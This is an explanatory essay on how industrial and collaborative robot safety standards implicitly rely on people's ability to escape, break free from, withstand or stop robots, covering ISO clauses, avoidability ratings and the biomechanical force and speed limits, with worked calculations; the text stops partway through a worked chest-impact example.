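# Human physical strength as a hidden safety assumption in robot standards

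## What does it mean for a person to be able to overpower a robot?

Robot safety standards set out how to build and install a robot so that it does not injure people nearby. Most of the protection they describe comes from the machine or its surroundings, such as fences, sensors, and limits on speed and force. Some of it may also come from a person's ability to withstand contact with the machine, break free of it, get away from it, or stop it, for example by pressing a red button. Overpowerability is a name for this ability, though no standard uses the word.

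In August 2021, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a plan for a humanoid robot, which is a robot with arms and a roughly human shape that usually walks on two legs. He said Tesla was designing it so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work* (Mihalascu, 2021) gave its weight as 57 kg and its top speed as 8 km/h, and CarsGuide reported that it would carry 20 kg and deadlift 68 kg, which is more than its own weight. Nobody could check these figures at the announcement because an actor in a body suit stood in for the robot, as *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* (Morris, 2021) reported. The figures describe a 2021 plan and are no guide to the humanoids that companies build now.

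Still, the remark is useful because Musk openly based a limit for the machine on what a person can do, which standards do only implicitly. In a follow-up remark that The Drive quoted, he said of the speed limit, "if you can run faster than that, it'll be fine". A fit adult can outrun something moving at 8 km/h, at least for a while, but a person with a walking frame cannot, and neither can a fit adult trapped in a dead-end corridor. Running also doesn't help someone whose sleeve is already caught in the gripper.

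### Four different abilities

"Overpower" is too loose a word to compare with a rule, so it helps to divide it into separate abilities. The accident examples in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes for its inspectors, fit the four abilities fairly well.

Withstanding a blow from a robot depends mostly on skin, soft tissue and bone, and little on muscle. In one case, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the manipulator (the robot's arm) struck the worker's hand. By then, the worker's only remaining protection against injury was the hand's ability to take the blow.

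Breaking free is a different problem. Another worker entered the space around a material-handling robot while it was running automatically, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. To escape, a person pinned this way has to push the arm back or find enough slack to wriggle loose.

OSHA describes a case in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor. The sensor then sent a signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm hit the worker. To get away, the worker would have had to notice the restart and move before the arm arrived.

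In the last example, a robot made a move that the person programming it did not expect, and struck them. OSHA lists a missing enabling device as one possible cause. An enabling device is a switch on the handheld control that permits motion only while the worker holds it in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or clenching it stops the robot and takes almost no strength, whereas stopping the robot by holding its arm back may take a great deal.

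A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. Someone whom a robot presses gently against a wall may feel no pain and still be unable to move. A sprinter can outrun any slow machine, but not once it has hold of a wrist. A frail worker with a button within reach can stop a press that nobody could hold open, but a very strong worker with both arms trapped cannot use a button two metres away. Musk's sentence is a promise that people can get away and, more or less, break free. It does not cover how hard the robot might hit them or whether they can switch it off.

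OSHA's lists of possible causes also give a reason for caution. They include inadequate fencing, a badly placed post, power that nobody had locked out, and poor visibility, but not the worker's weakness or slowness. Inspectors see a missing safeguard in these accidents rather than a lack of strength.

### Who writes the standards, and when they bind

Most of the relevant documents come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. One of its technical committees drafts standards for machinery safety in general, and another drafts those for robotics. A draft becomes an International Standard if at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote approve it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general machinery standard, lists trade unions and organisations for people with special needs, alongside manufacturers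 and safety authorities, among the groups that had the chance to take part. Their inclusion matters for questions of strength because committees of engineers could otherwise design for people like themselves.

ISO standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts can give them force. In the European Union, machinery law does this. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, the regulation sets mandatory health and safety requirements, and harmonised European standards supply most of the technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product made to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the older Machinery Directive, according to a document on the Northern Ireland Assembly website. In the United States, OSHA refers its inspectors to the national version of the ISO robot standard and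 advises employers to make compliance a contractual obligation for the firms that install their robots.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) is at the top of a hierarchy of standards. It is a "type-A" standard, which covers basic concepts for all machinery. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines, and type-C standards cover a particular kind of machine, such as a robot. A type-C standard takes precedence where it differs from the others. So if a robot standard relied on a human reflex in some situation, the general principles above it would not overrule that.

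### The order of protection, and where people enter the sum

Designers who follow ISO 12100 work through three steps in a fixed order. They first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the design. They then add guards and protective devices for any hazard that remains. They turn last to "information for use", meaning warnings, signals and the instruction handbook. This approach rests on ISO's stated premise that a hazard without protective measures will "sooner or later lead to harm". Under OSHA's stricter guidance, neither warnings nor complementary measures, which include emergency stops, should be the main protection against any risk that starts out as medium or higher.

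Designers consider human ability when they first estimate how large a risk is, although the general scheme relies on an alert and capable person only last. That ordering seems to leave little room for counting on a person's ability to overpower the robot.

ISO 12100 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and avoidability, which is the chance that a person can escape or limit the harm once the danger arises. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) reproduces the factors that designers should weigh when judging avoidability. They include whether the person is skilled, how suddenly the harm develops, how aware of the risk people are, and their ability to avoid it, with the examples "reflex, agility, possibility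 of escape". Strength is not among the examples, but it appears in a separate ISO 12100 clause on the limits of use, where designers have to consider users with limited "size, strength, etc.". A hurried team could easily apply one clause without thinking of the other.

In the Warren Forensics article, engineer Chad Jones gives a plumbing example that shows how an assumption about the body gets into an estimate of whether people can avoid a hazard. Water at 120 °F (49 °C) takes 290 seconds to burn someone. Most people feel pain at about 118 °F, so they pull away long before they are burned, and the hazard counts as easy to avoid. Above 140 °F (60 °C), the burn takes less than a second and hardly anyone reacts in time. Jones adds that sick people, small children and the elderly can be exceptions to the first case, so the estimate may not hold for them.

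For moving machinery, ISO has published worked methods in a technical report, ISO/TR 14121-2, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) reprints in full. In one of them, the estimator may treat avoidance as possible if parts move at less than 0.25 m/s and the worker is familiar with the risk, can notice the danger and is capable of reacting. The top speed of Musk's robot, 8 km/h or 2.2 m/s, is about nine times that limit. The two tests give different answers because outrunning a robot presumes a head start, while the 0.25 m/s figure is about dodging a part that is already close.

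Another method in the same report turns the judgement into arithmetic. The estimator scores the frequency of exposure (Fr), the probability of a hazardous event (Pr) and avoidance (Av), then adds them to get a class:

Cl = Fr + Pr + Av

Avoidance scores 1 if it is likely, 3 if it is possible and 5 if it is impossible. Suppose a worker comes near a slow-moving part every hour (Fr = 5), a hazardous event is possible (Pr = 3), and there is enough room to step clear (Av = 3). These add up to a class of 11. For a worker in the same spot who cannot step clear, the class rises to 13, although the machine is the same. The estimator then looks up the risk in a table of class against severity. Estimators should make the worst credible assumption for every factor, but this accounts for a slow worker only if someone involved in the estimate thinks of one.

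The same judgement also affects how reliable the electronics must be. Functional safety is the design of control systems so that their safety functions, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens, work with a stated reliability even after faults. The standard for this, ISO 13849-1, grades each safety function by performance level, from a (the least demanding) to e. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, which BSI (2023) explains are failures that prevent the function from operating when required or make that less likely. Level d permits fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million. To find the level a machine needs, designers again consider severity, exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers, explains the 2023 edition's five factors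 for judging avoidance. Avoidance is rated "scarcely possible" if the hazard arises too fast, there is no physical room to avoid it, or people cannot perceive it. Unskilled users and complicated operation justify that rating only in combination with other unfavourable factors. Where an injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, the rating decides between level d and level e, so an optimistic view of workers' ability to avoid harm can allow a control system to fail dangerously ten times as often.

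### The robot standards and the collaborative methods

Three documents come up often. ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots. Its current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. ISO/TS 15066, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), added requirements for collaborative applications, robot tasks in which people and a moving robot may share a space. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of it. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which help people in daily life outside industry.

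The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. The distinction matters for safety. OSHA warns that even a harmless-looking robot with a payload of 3 kg can do very dangerous work. The payload could be a blade, for example.

There are four methods for letting people and robots share a space:

- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it.
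- Hand-guided control lets the worker steer the robot directly, and the robot moves only while the worker holds down a control.
- Power and force limiting permits contact but caps the force and pressure on the body.
- A safety-rated monitored stop holds the robot still, with its power on, while someone is in the space; designers use it together with one of the other methods.

### How to tell whether a rule depends on overpowerability

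One way to test whether a rule depends on people being able to overpower the robot is to imagine a person who is weaker, or slower to react, than the drafters assumed, while keeping the machine, task and safeguards the same. The rule depends on this ability if the protection then fails, and not otherwise. This is a better test than checking whether the standard mentions human ability, because a mention doesn't show that people's safety relies on it.

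A locked fence protects people however strong they are, because it keeps them away from the robot. The speed limit for programming a robot from inside its fence depends more on the person's physical abilities. OSHA describes that speed, at most 250 mm/s, as "slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact", so a person who cannot move clear in time loses that protection. But the same person is also holding an enabling device, and may still stop the robot by letting go. The rule therefore fails completely only for someone who can neither move clear in time nor stop the robot.

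The test also has to be applied to each ability separately. A limit on contact force doesn't depend on a person's strength or running speed, but it does depend on their body withstanding the permitted force, which someone with fragile bones might not be able to do. Some rules instead depend on people not exceeding a physical limit. For example, the stopping distance in front of a light curtain is sufficient only if people approach no faster than a set speed. This is also an assumption about the human body, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to overpower the machine.

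## Where do robot standards count on people escaping, breaking free or stopping the machine?

Safety around the first industrial robots depended on keeping people away, not on their ability to overpower the machines. *Safety of Industrial Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012) describes early hydraulic robots that were large and powerful, with a huge mechanical advantage over other devices of the time. Their controls were simple and not truly reliable, so factories caged the robots off and let nobody near.

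Fryman and Matthias say robots went behind fences both because no one could hold them back and because their controls were unreliable. The two faults made each other worse. Either reliable controls or a person's ability to push the arm away would have reduced the danger, but people near an early hydraulic robot could not count on its controls to stop it or on their own strength to push it away.

Japan took the same course. *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) reports that the government issued its robot rules in 1983 after a number of accidents, and based them on isolating people from working robots with guards and with interlocks that stop the machine when someone opens the gate. A Japanese industrial standard followed, and the drafters of the first edition of ISO 10218 drew on it.

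Fryman and Matthias note that caging worked for normal operations, which needed no human intervention. But people still had to go inside the fence to program the robots, check the programs and clear jams, often with the power on. Most of the clauses that count on human ability are about these people.

### Reduced speed and the time to get away

ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first edition of ISO 10218, rests on two principles. Nobody should be in the fenced space while the robot runs automatically, and designers should remove or at least reduce the hazards for anyone who has to enter at other times. Workers usually enter to "teach" the robot, using a handheld control called a pendant to move the arm from point to point while the robot stores the positions.

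Every movement that the worker starts from the pendant has to stay within a "reduced speed", which ISO defines as one that should leave people enough time "either to withdraw from hazardous motions or to stop the robot". The clause therefore relies on two of the four abilities, getting away and stopping the machine, and does not assume that anyone can take a blow or pull free. The *Product Manual* for ABB's IRB 6400R robot repeats the definition almost word for word, so users were given the same reasoning.

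A later clause recommends the familiar maximum of 250 mm/s. ISO adds that the acceptable speed depends on the layout of the installation and the forces the robot exerts. Force would not matter if everyone got out of the way in time, so ISO seems to have allowed for people who don't.

In the United States, the Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999) turned the ceiling into a requirement and gave the same reason for it. Neither definition puts a number on "sufficient time", but the arithmetic is simple. The time available is the distance to the arm divided by its speed:

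t = d / v

At 250 mm/s, an arm reaches a worker 450 mm away in 1.8 seconds and one 100 mm away in 0.4 seconds. In that time the worker has to notice the movement, realise that it is wrong, and step back or stop the robot. The robot's strength does not change how much time the worker has, only how badly the arm injures a worker who reacts too slowly.

The American standard includes a figure for human speed in its formula for how far from the hazard to place a light curtain. Designers have to assume that a hand moves towards the robot at 1.6 m/s or more, which is cautious because it allows for a fast person. For someone backing away, the cautious assumption would be a slow person, but the standard's definition of slow speed gives no figure for how slowly a person might move. Whoever sets the robot's speed has to choose one that gives the worker time.

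The time a worker has to get away also depends on where on the arm the 250 mm/s limit applies. ISO's 1992 standard applies it at the mechanical interface, the plate to which the tool attaches, and the German insurers' guidance, DGUV's *Industrial robots*, also applies it at the tool holder. Suppose the arm is turning about its base, with the plate 1 m from the axis and moving at 250 mm/s. The tip of a tool that sticks out another 0.5 m then moves at 375 mm/s, which cuts the time to get away by a third. The American standard applies the limit at the tool's working point, but warns the worker that other parts of the robot may be moving faster.

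A person who has time to escape also needs somewhere to go, so the Robotic Industries Association's American standard requires a gap of at least 0.45 m between the robot's operating space and any wall, post or machine that could trap the person teaching it. If there is no such gap, extra devices have to stop the robot while anyone is near the trapping point. Saito and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 has a similar clearance of 500 mm for collaborative applications. The American standard also requires that a person can easily unlock an interlocked gate from the inside, with or without power, wherever someone's whole body could be in the space. These clauses all provide for escape by a person who is able to move.

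### What the 2025 edition keeps

The current edition still has a manual reduced-speed mode, alongside a manual high-speed mode, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The main change is in how the robot stays within the reduced-speed limit. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes a newly formulated safety function that continuously monitors the speed of the robot's parts and keeps it below the limit. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, an engineer at the automation company welcomes the clarification that Class II robots must have safe speed monitoring in reduced-speed mode. Robots are Class II unless they qualify for Class I, which requires the manufacturer to test the arm's maximum force.

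It is not clear from these accounts whether the 2025 edition still justifies reduced speed on the grounds that it gives people time to withdraw or stop the robot. OSHA's manual still uses this reasoning, and a monitored speed limit doesn't replace it. Monitoring makes it much less likely that a fault will speed up the arm, but a slow arm can still reach a person who does not move, and that person's safety then depends on something else.

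### Letting go or clenching

Robot standards usually rely on a switch to stop the machine. In 1992, ISO required a pendant used inside the fence to have an emergency stop and "hold-to-run" controls, which move the robot only while the worker operates them. ISO required a separate enabling device only for speeds above the reduced speed. Hold-to-run controls stop the robot if a frightened worker lets go, but the robot keeps moving if the worker grips harder.

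The three-position enabling switch permits motion only in its middle position. The Robotic Industries Association required it on new pendants starting with the 1999 edition of its standard, explaining in a note that tests had shown people in an emergency may either drop what they are holding or grip it tighter. The switch relies on the worker's ability to stop the machine, but either reaction is enough to do so.

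The worker still has to hold the switch lightly and steadily, perhaps for a long time, and the American note recommends that designers consider the strain. If the worker freezes with the switch in the middle position, the switch won't stop the robot. A colleague nearby can't control the robot without a switch of their own, so the American standard requires a second person in the robot's space to have either a switch or extra clearance and safeguards.

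The switch still works on a stronger robot, provided the brakes can hold the arm, but a faster robot travels further before it stops. If half a second passes between the first sign of trouble and standstill, an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels at most 125 mm, while one moving at 2 m/s could travel a metre. ISO also warned in 1992 that a robot's kinetic energy makes it impossible to predict adequately where it will come to rest after an emergency stop.

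The 2025 edition still includes the switch. It has a clause on the enabling function, and ISO lists the international standard for three-position switches among the documents the edition depends on. However, Nelson Shea (2022), who led the working group, indicates in slides on the draft that Class I robots, the weakest, need not have the switch built into their pendants. If so, the committee would be relying on the robot's low force where it once relied on a person's grip, which is closer to the idea of a machine that people can overpower.

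The same switch can also work without anyone holding it or staying alert. To monitor whether a robot was standing still, Saito and colleagues mounted three-position switches on the base of an arm joint. Unintended movement of the joint pressed the switches out of their middle position and cut the power. The device detected movement within 0.4 mm.

### When the robot moves too fast to dodge

Sometimes a worker has to watch a program run at full speed from inside the fence, for example to see how the robot interacts with other equipment. The American standard allows this only as a special mode, with different rules from those for teaching. The worker has to stay outside the programmed path, which, according to a note, means not having to move to avoid the robot. Only one person may be inside. The first cycle has to run at slow speed, and the worker then raises the speed in steps, holding the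 enabling device throughout.

So the drafters counted on the worker stepping aside at 250 mm/s, but not at higher speeds. For those speeds, they kept the enabling switch and replaced the reliance on escape with a rule about where to stand. DGUV's guidance for the equivalent mode in Germany makes high speed harder to leave on by accident. The worker has to press an extra button to select it, and the selection lapses if the enabling switch stays unused for more than five minutes.

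### Moving the arm with the power off

Stopping a robot does not free a person it has already pinned, because an arm that stops and locks its brakes keeps pressing where it is. A robot that has to balance may fall, which is worse. The clause that comes closest to having people physically overpower a robot therefore applies after the drive power has gone.

In 1992, ISO required some means of moving the robot's joints in an emergency. With the power off, this could be a valve that releases the pressure in a hydraulic system or a manual release for the brakes. With the power on, someone could use the controls to reverse the motion. The Robotic Industries Association required that every robot's axes be movable without drive power. It called a method that one person can operate "preferred" but didn't require it, so a robot that takes two people to move can still comply. ISO's 2006 edition and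 both parts of its 2025 edition also have clauses on movement without drive power.

This provision relies on breaking free, though often with someone else's strength. A person with an arm across their chest may be unable to reach the brake release, so a colleague has to know where it is and then push. Whether they succeed depends on the weight of the arm. Ignoring friction, the upward force needed to hold up a horizontal arm is

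F = m g r / L

where m is the mass of the arm, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), r is the distance from the joint to the arm's centre of mass, and L is the distance from the joint to the rescuer's hands. Take a 50 kg arm with its centre of mass 0.6 m from the joint. A rescuer lifting at 1.2 m has to supply about 245 N, which is like lifting 25 kg. For a 400 kg arm of the same shape, the figure is about 1,960 N, or 200 kg, and no single rescuer will manage that.

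Counterweights or springs can carry most of this load, and ISO permits manual brake release as an emergency means only where the arm's weight is balanced in this way. Otherwise, releasing the brake could drop the arm onto the person underneath. The American standard also warns that gravity and releasing the brakes can create additional hazards, and it recommends training people for such emergencies. This provision fails the test of imagining a weaker person more clearly than any other in the robot standards, because a rescuer who cannot move the arm has to wait for someone who can, or for lifting equipment.

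A related clause covers robots that people program by leading the arm around by hand. ISO required a way to switch the power off safely during this work, and counterbalancing where necessary. It also required designers to consider human strength for any part of the robot that people are meant to handle. ISO therefore treats strength as a limit on how much work the design may require of people, not as a reason to accept a more dangerous robot.

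### How a belief about escape changes the required safeguards

The clauses so far are instructions for workers and designers. Avoidability less visibly affects the performance level that a safety function needs under ISO 13849-1.

Suppose a worker reaches into a robot's working area many times an hour to load parts, a light curtain has to stop the arm each time, and a blow from the arm could cause lasting injury. If the arm moves slowly and the worker has open floor behind them, the designer may rate avoidance as "possible", and the stopping function then needs level d. If a new program makes the arm too fast to dodge, the rating changes to "scarcely possible" and the function needs level e.

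A thousand such installations, each running for 8,000 hours a year, would run for 8 million hours in total. Over that time, level d allows fewer than eight dangerous failures and level e fewer than 0.8. Most of these failures would injure nobody, since someone would also have to reach in before the fault was noticed. The stricter level is meant for cases where that person can't count on jumping back, and the machine will lack it if the designer wrongly assumed that they could.

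For robots, the committee has often made this choice in advance. KEBA's engineers say that the previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d with a duplicated design known as category 3, and that the revision keeps level d but allows other ways to achieve it. ISO 13849-1 assigns level d to serious injuries where exposure is frequent and escape is possible, but also where exposure is rare and escape is scarcely possible, so the requirement does not show that the committee assumed people could escape. Those who install robots still have to make this judgement, since ISO (2025) includes a worked example of it in the part on robot applications.

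The Robotic Industries Association used a similar scheme in 1999, with more drastic consequences. Avoidance was "likely" if the person could move out of the way, had enough warning or reaction time, or faced a robot slower than 250 mm/s. The opposite conditions made it "not likely". Assessors had to use the most restrictive criterion that applied, so avoidance was "not likely" if the worker could not move away, even when the robot was slow.

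For a frequent hazard that could cause only slight injury, a rating of "not likely" called for guards or sensors that block access or stop the robot. A rating of "likely" allowed simple barriers without interlocks, clearance from the hazard, written procedures and protective equipment. For a frequent hazard that could cause serious injury, "not likely" called for eliminating the hazard or replacing it with a lesser one if at all possible, while "likely" required only guards or sensors.

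Assessors rated the chance of escape again once the safeguards were in place. When a serious hazard remained but people encountered it infrequently, the assessor could end the assessment if escape seemed likely, but had to add more protection and repeat it if escape seemed unlikely. Under the standard, slowing the robot can also improve the rating, which makes sense as long as the worker can use the extra time to escape.

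A robot's strength has little effect in this scheme. A stronger robot may cause a worse injury, but the American table has only two grades of severity, slight and serious. Once a robot is strong enough to cause a serious injury, making it five times stronger doesn't change the result.

### The 80-watt robot

Japan's rules set a different kind of limit, on the power of the robot itself. According to Kawasaki Robotics' *e-News* (2013), employers had to fence off any industrial robot with an output of more than 80 W. People could work next to less powerful robots without a fence.

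No stated reason for the 80 W figure seems to be on record, so reading it as the power of a robot that a person could resist is a guess. Neither Kawasaki's newsletter nor Saito and colleagues' history of the rules gives a reason. In *The consideration on the safe work condition of industrial robots*, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2014) describe the figure as a limit on rated motor power. They measured the force that motors of about 80 W exert on an operator and considered the risk at that level, but their summary reports neither the size of the force nor a reason for the threshold.

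Mechanics shows why such a measurement was worth making. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the steady force available from a given power is

F = P / v

Ignoring losses, 80 W is enough to push with 80 N at 1 m/s, 320 N at 250 mm/s or 800 N at 100 mm/s. Gears trade speed for force in this way. A robot under the threshold could therefore push weakly when it moves fast but very hard when it moves slowly, so the threshold doesn't reliably protect someone trapped against a wall. A power cap is also a poor guide to the severity of a sudden impact, which depends on the mass of the arm as well.

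Engineers associate the same 80 W figure with ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the edition that introduced collaborative operation, along with a 150 N cap on static force. The match with Japan's threshold suggests a common origin, though that is a guess. A power cap alone allows a robot to push harder the slower it moves. Below about 0.53 m/s, 80 W would allow more than 150 N, so the force cap is the stricter limit. A force of 150 N is about the weight of 15 kg. Most adults could probably push back that hard from a good stance, but perhaps not with one arm pinned, and a frail person might not manage it at all.

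The 2011 edition dropped the fixed numbers. Saito and colleagues write that it only outlined the measures for collaborative operation, including power or force limiting, and left detailed specifications to designers' risk assessments or other ISO standards. Limits for particular body parts came in 2016.

Japan relaxed its restrictions in the same period. In 2011, Saito's institute surveyed robot makers and users for the labour ministry. It received answers from 36 manufacturers and 14 users, and 42% expected the government to permit collaborative operation. In 2013 the Cabinet Office's regulatory reform office proposed letting people work beside robots of more than 80 W if employers took measures based on risk assessment or ISO standards. The labour ministry made this change that December by revising the official rules for interpreting the ordinance, leaving the ordinance itself unchanged.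 The revised rules also called for technical documentation.

The old threshold was crude, but an employer could check it by reading the motor's rating. A risk assessment can deal with force, speed and layout much better, provided the assessor knows what tends to go wrong. But in the survey, 44% of the manufacturers and 36% of the users collected no information on accidents or near misses. Saito and colleagues concluded that such firms' assessments might be insufficient, which is partly why they pressed for the documentation.

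### The clauses side by side

The table lists what each provision relies on, and what happens when the robot is stronger or faster than the person.

| Provision | Ability relied on | If the robot is stronger | If the robot is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence during automatic operation | None | No change, if the fence can contain the robot | No change, if the robot stops before anyone who opens the gate can reach it |
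| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | Getting away or stopping the robot | Same time to react, but a worse injury for anyone too slow | Less time to react, if the limit fails or a long tool extends past the measuring point |
| Clearance of 0.45 to 0.5 m | Getting away | A trapped person is less able to push free | Less time to reach the clear space |
| Three-position enabling switch | Stopping the robot | No change, if the brakes hold | The arm travels further before it stops |
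| High-speed program checks inside the fence | Stopping the robot, and standing outside its path | A worse injury if the arm leaves its path | Escape is unrealistic, so the worker's position matters more |
| Movement without drive power | Breaking free, often with a rescuer | If the arm is also heavier, one person may be unable to move it | No change, because the robot has already stopped |
| Avoidability rating | Getting away | No change once the possible injury counts as serious | The rating should worsen and require more protection, but only if the assessor notices |
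| Caps of 80 W and 150 N | Withstanding contact, and perhaps breaking free | The 150 N cap rules out a harder push, but 80 W alone does not | At 80 W the steady push gets weaker, but an impact can get harder |

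## How does power and force limiting set how hard a robot may hit or press a person?

The earlier caps of 80 W and 150 N applied to the whole robot, whichever part of a person it touched. Power and force limiting replaced them with separate force and pressure limits for each region of the human body. Designers use those limits to calculate how fast the robot may move.

Power and force limiting relies mainly on people being able to withstand contact, so they do not need to overpower the robot. But it covers only the contacts that the designer foresaw, and only while the controller keeps the robot within its limits.

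DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the usual ways to stay within the force and pressure limits. Sensors in the robot measure force or torque, the controller limits speed and range of movement, and designers add padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers.

The limits depend on whether the body part the robot contacts can recoil. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), defines quasi-static contact as contact in which the robot can clamp a body part against something else. In transient contact, the body part is free to recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of these limits, adds that a transient contact lasts less than half a second.

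### Where the numbers come from

The first limits came from the German accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, their research institute searched the literature and databases for injuries from external loads and published its recommendations in 2009. Their principle was that a contact might load the skin and underlying tissue but must not cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting skeletal damage. Muttray, Melia and colleagues quote this principle in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014) but warn that the recommendations could only be a rough guide because researchers knew so little about the effects of such contacts.

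Muttray's team at the University of Mainz tried to fill part of the gap by measuring when pressure starts to hurt. They tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal industry workers. A machine pressed a small metal tip with rounded corners against each of 29 places on the body, steadily raising the force until the volunteer felt pain. A film on the tip measured how the pressure was distributed. Each volunteer completed three rounds.

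Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle in the cheek, the median volunteer felt pain at 15 N, the most sensitive tenth at 9 N, and the least sensitive tenth at 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 N, and the same two groups felt pain at 35 N and 102 N. Women had lower thresholds than men, and metalworkers tended to have higher ones than everyone else. Age made little difference.

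The team counted 16 slight bruises, on 10 people, in 12,047 measurements. None appeared in the first round. They concluded that the pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but that this result does not readily apply to people who are ill.

ISO used the Mainz data for its pressure limits, which therefore mark the start of pain. The force limits are based on injury instead. According to DGUV's notes to its table, the insurers' institute reviewed 180 published sources and chose forces below the threshold for minor injuries (level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale).

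The limits for brief impacts draw on a third set of studies. People tolerate a short blow better than a sustained squeeze, so for most of the body ISO sets these limits at twice the clamping limits. DGUV says the literature supports a factor of at least two, and usually more, and considers ISO's choice conservative enough.

A robot can stay within the "onset of pain" pressure limits and still hurt a healthy adult. ISO set each limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of them felt pain at or below that pressure. For the chewing muscle, the limit is 110 N/cm² (newtons per square centimetre), but the most sensitive tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 34 N/cm² or less.

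### Limits for the hand, chest and head

This selection comes from the table that DGUV publishes and ISO adopted. The pressure column gives the range across the places tested in each region.

| Body region | Force when clamped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² |
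| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 140–210 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No increase | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | No increase | 110 N/cm² |

A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit, and the contact area determines which is reached first. If the pressure is even, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area, up to the force limit. At the breastbone, the limits are 120 N/cm² and 140 N, so the pressure limit is reached first when the contact area is below about 1.2 cm². A tool edge touching 0.2 cm² of skin there may press with only 24 N, while a padded robot forearm may press with the full 140 N.

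Zanella and colleagues suggest that designers who know the contact area can raise the force limit in proportion, so a contact area of 2 cm² would permit twice the speed of 1 cm². This works for the pressure limit but conflicts with DGUV's explanation of the force limit. DGUV says the force limit is needed particularly for broad and padded contacts, because a soft push can still overload deeper tissue. It adds that the push must not knock the person over.

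DGUV treats the head as a special case and tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch it, even if people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. If designers cannot rule out contact completely, they have to minimize it and measure it against the limits. Sensitive areas such as the eyes and larynx must never be touched. In practice this means keeping the arm low, turning edged tools away from the worker, and programming boundaries that the arm cannot cross. These measures are easier to arrange for a robot bolted to a bench than for one that walks.

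### From a force limit to a speed limit

To convert a force limit into a speed limit for the arm, ISO treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One is the effective mass of the robot, m_R, the part of its mass that takes part in the collision at the point of contact. The other is the effective mass of the struck body part, m_H. The spring represents skin and tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by one metre.

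Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. The spring shortens as long as the robot is moving faster than the body part. It is shortest, and the force greatest, at the moment when both move at the same speed, u. If nothing else pushes on either mass, momentum is the same before and at that moment:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) u

so

u = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The robot started with kinetic energy ½ m_R v². At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses together have ½ (m_R + m_H) u². The difference has gone into the spring. Putting in the value of u gives

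E = ½ m_R v² − ½ m_R² v² / (m_R + m_H) = ½ v² × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring pressed with force F shortens by F/k and stores

E = F² / (2k)

Setting the two expressions equal, with F as the force limit, and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Zanella and colleagues derive the same limit, although the last form of their equation misprints √(2 × stored energy) as the stored energy. ISO's own derivation assumes that the two bodies stay together after the collision. Zanella and colleagues explain that the limit does not depend on this assumption, because the tissue takes its greatest load before the bodies could bounce apart.

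The permitted speed rises in direct proportion to the force limit. Softer tissue also allows a faster robot, and so does a lighter robot.

### A worked example for the chest

For a brief blow to the chest, the force limit is 280 N and the stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The usual effective mass for the chest is 40 kg. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg,

v = (280 / √25,000) × √(1/10 + 1/40) = 1.77 × 0.354 ≈ 0.63 m/s

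This is a slow walking pace. The person's exact mass hardly matters here, since using 30 kg instead of 40 kg raises the answer only to 0.65 m/s.

Now suppose that a walking robot bumps into someone with its torso and that its full 90 kg counts:

v = 1.77 × √(1/90 + 1/40) ≈ 0.34 m/s

If the same robot walks into the person at 1.5 m/s, an ordinary human walking speed, the equation can be turned round to find the peak force:

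F = v × √(k × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)) = 1.5 × √(25,000 × 27.7) ≈ 1,250 N

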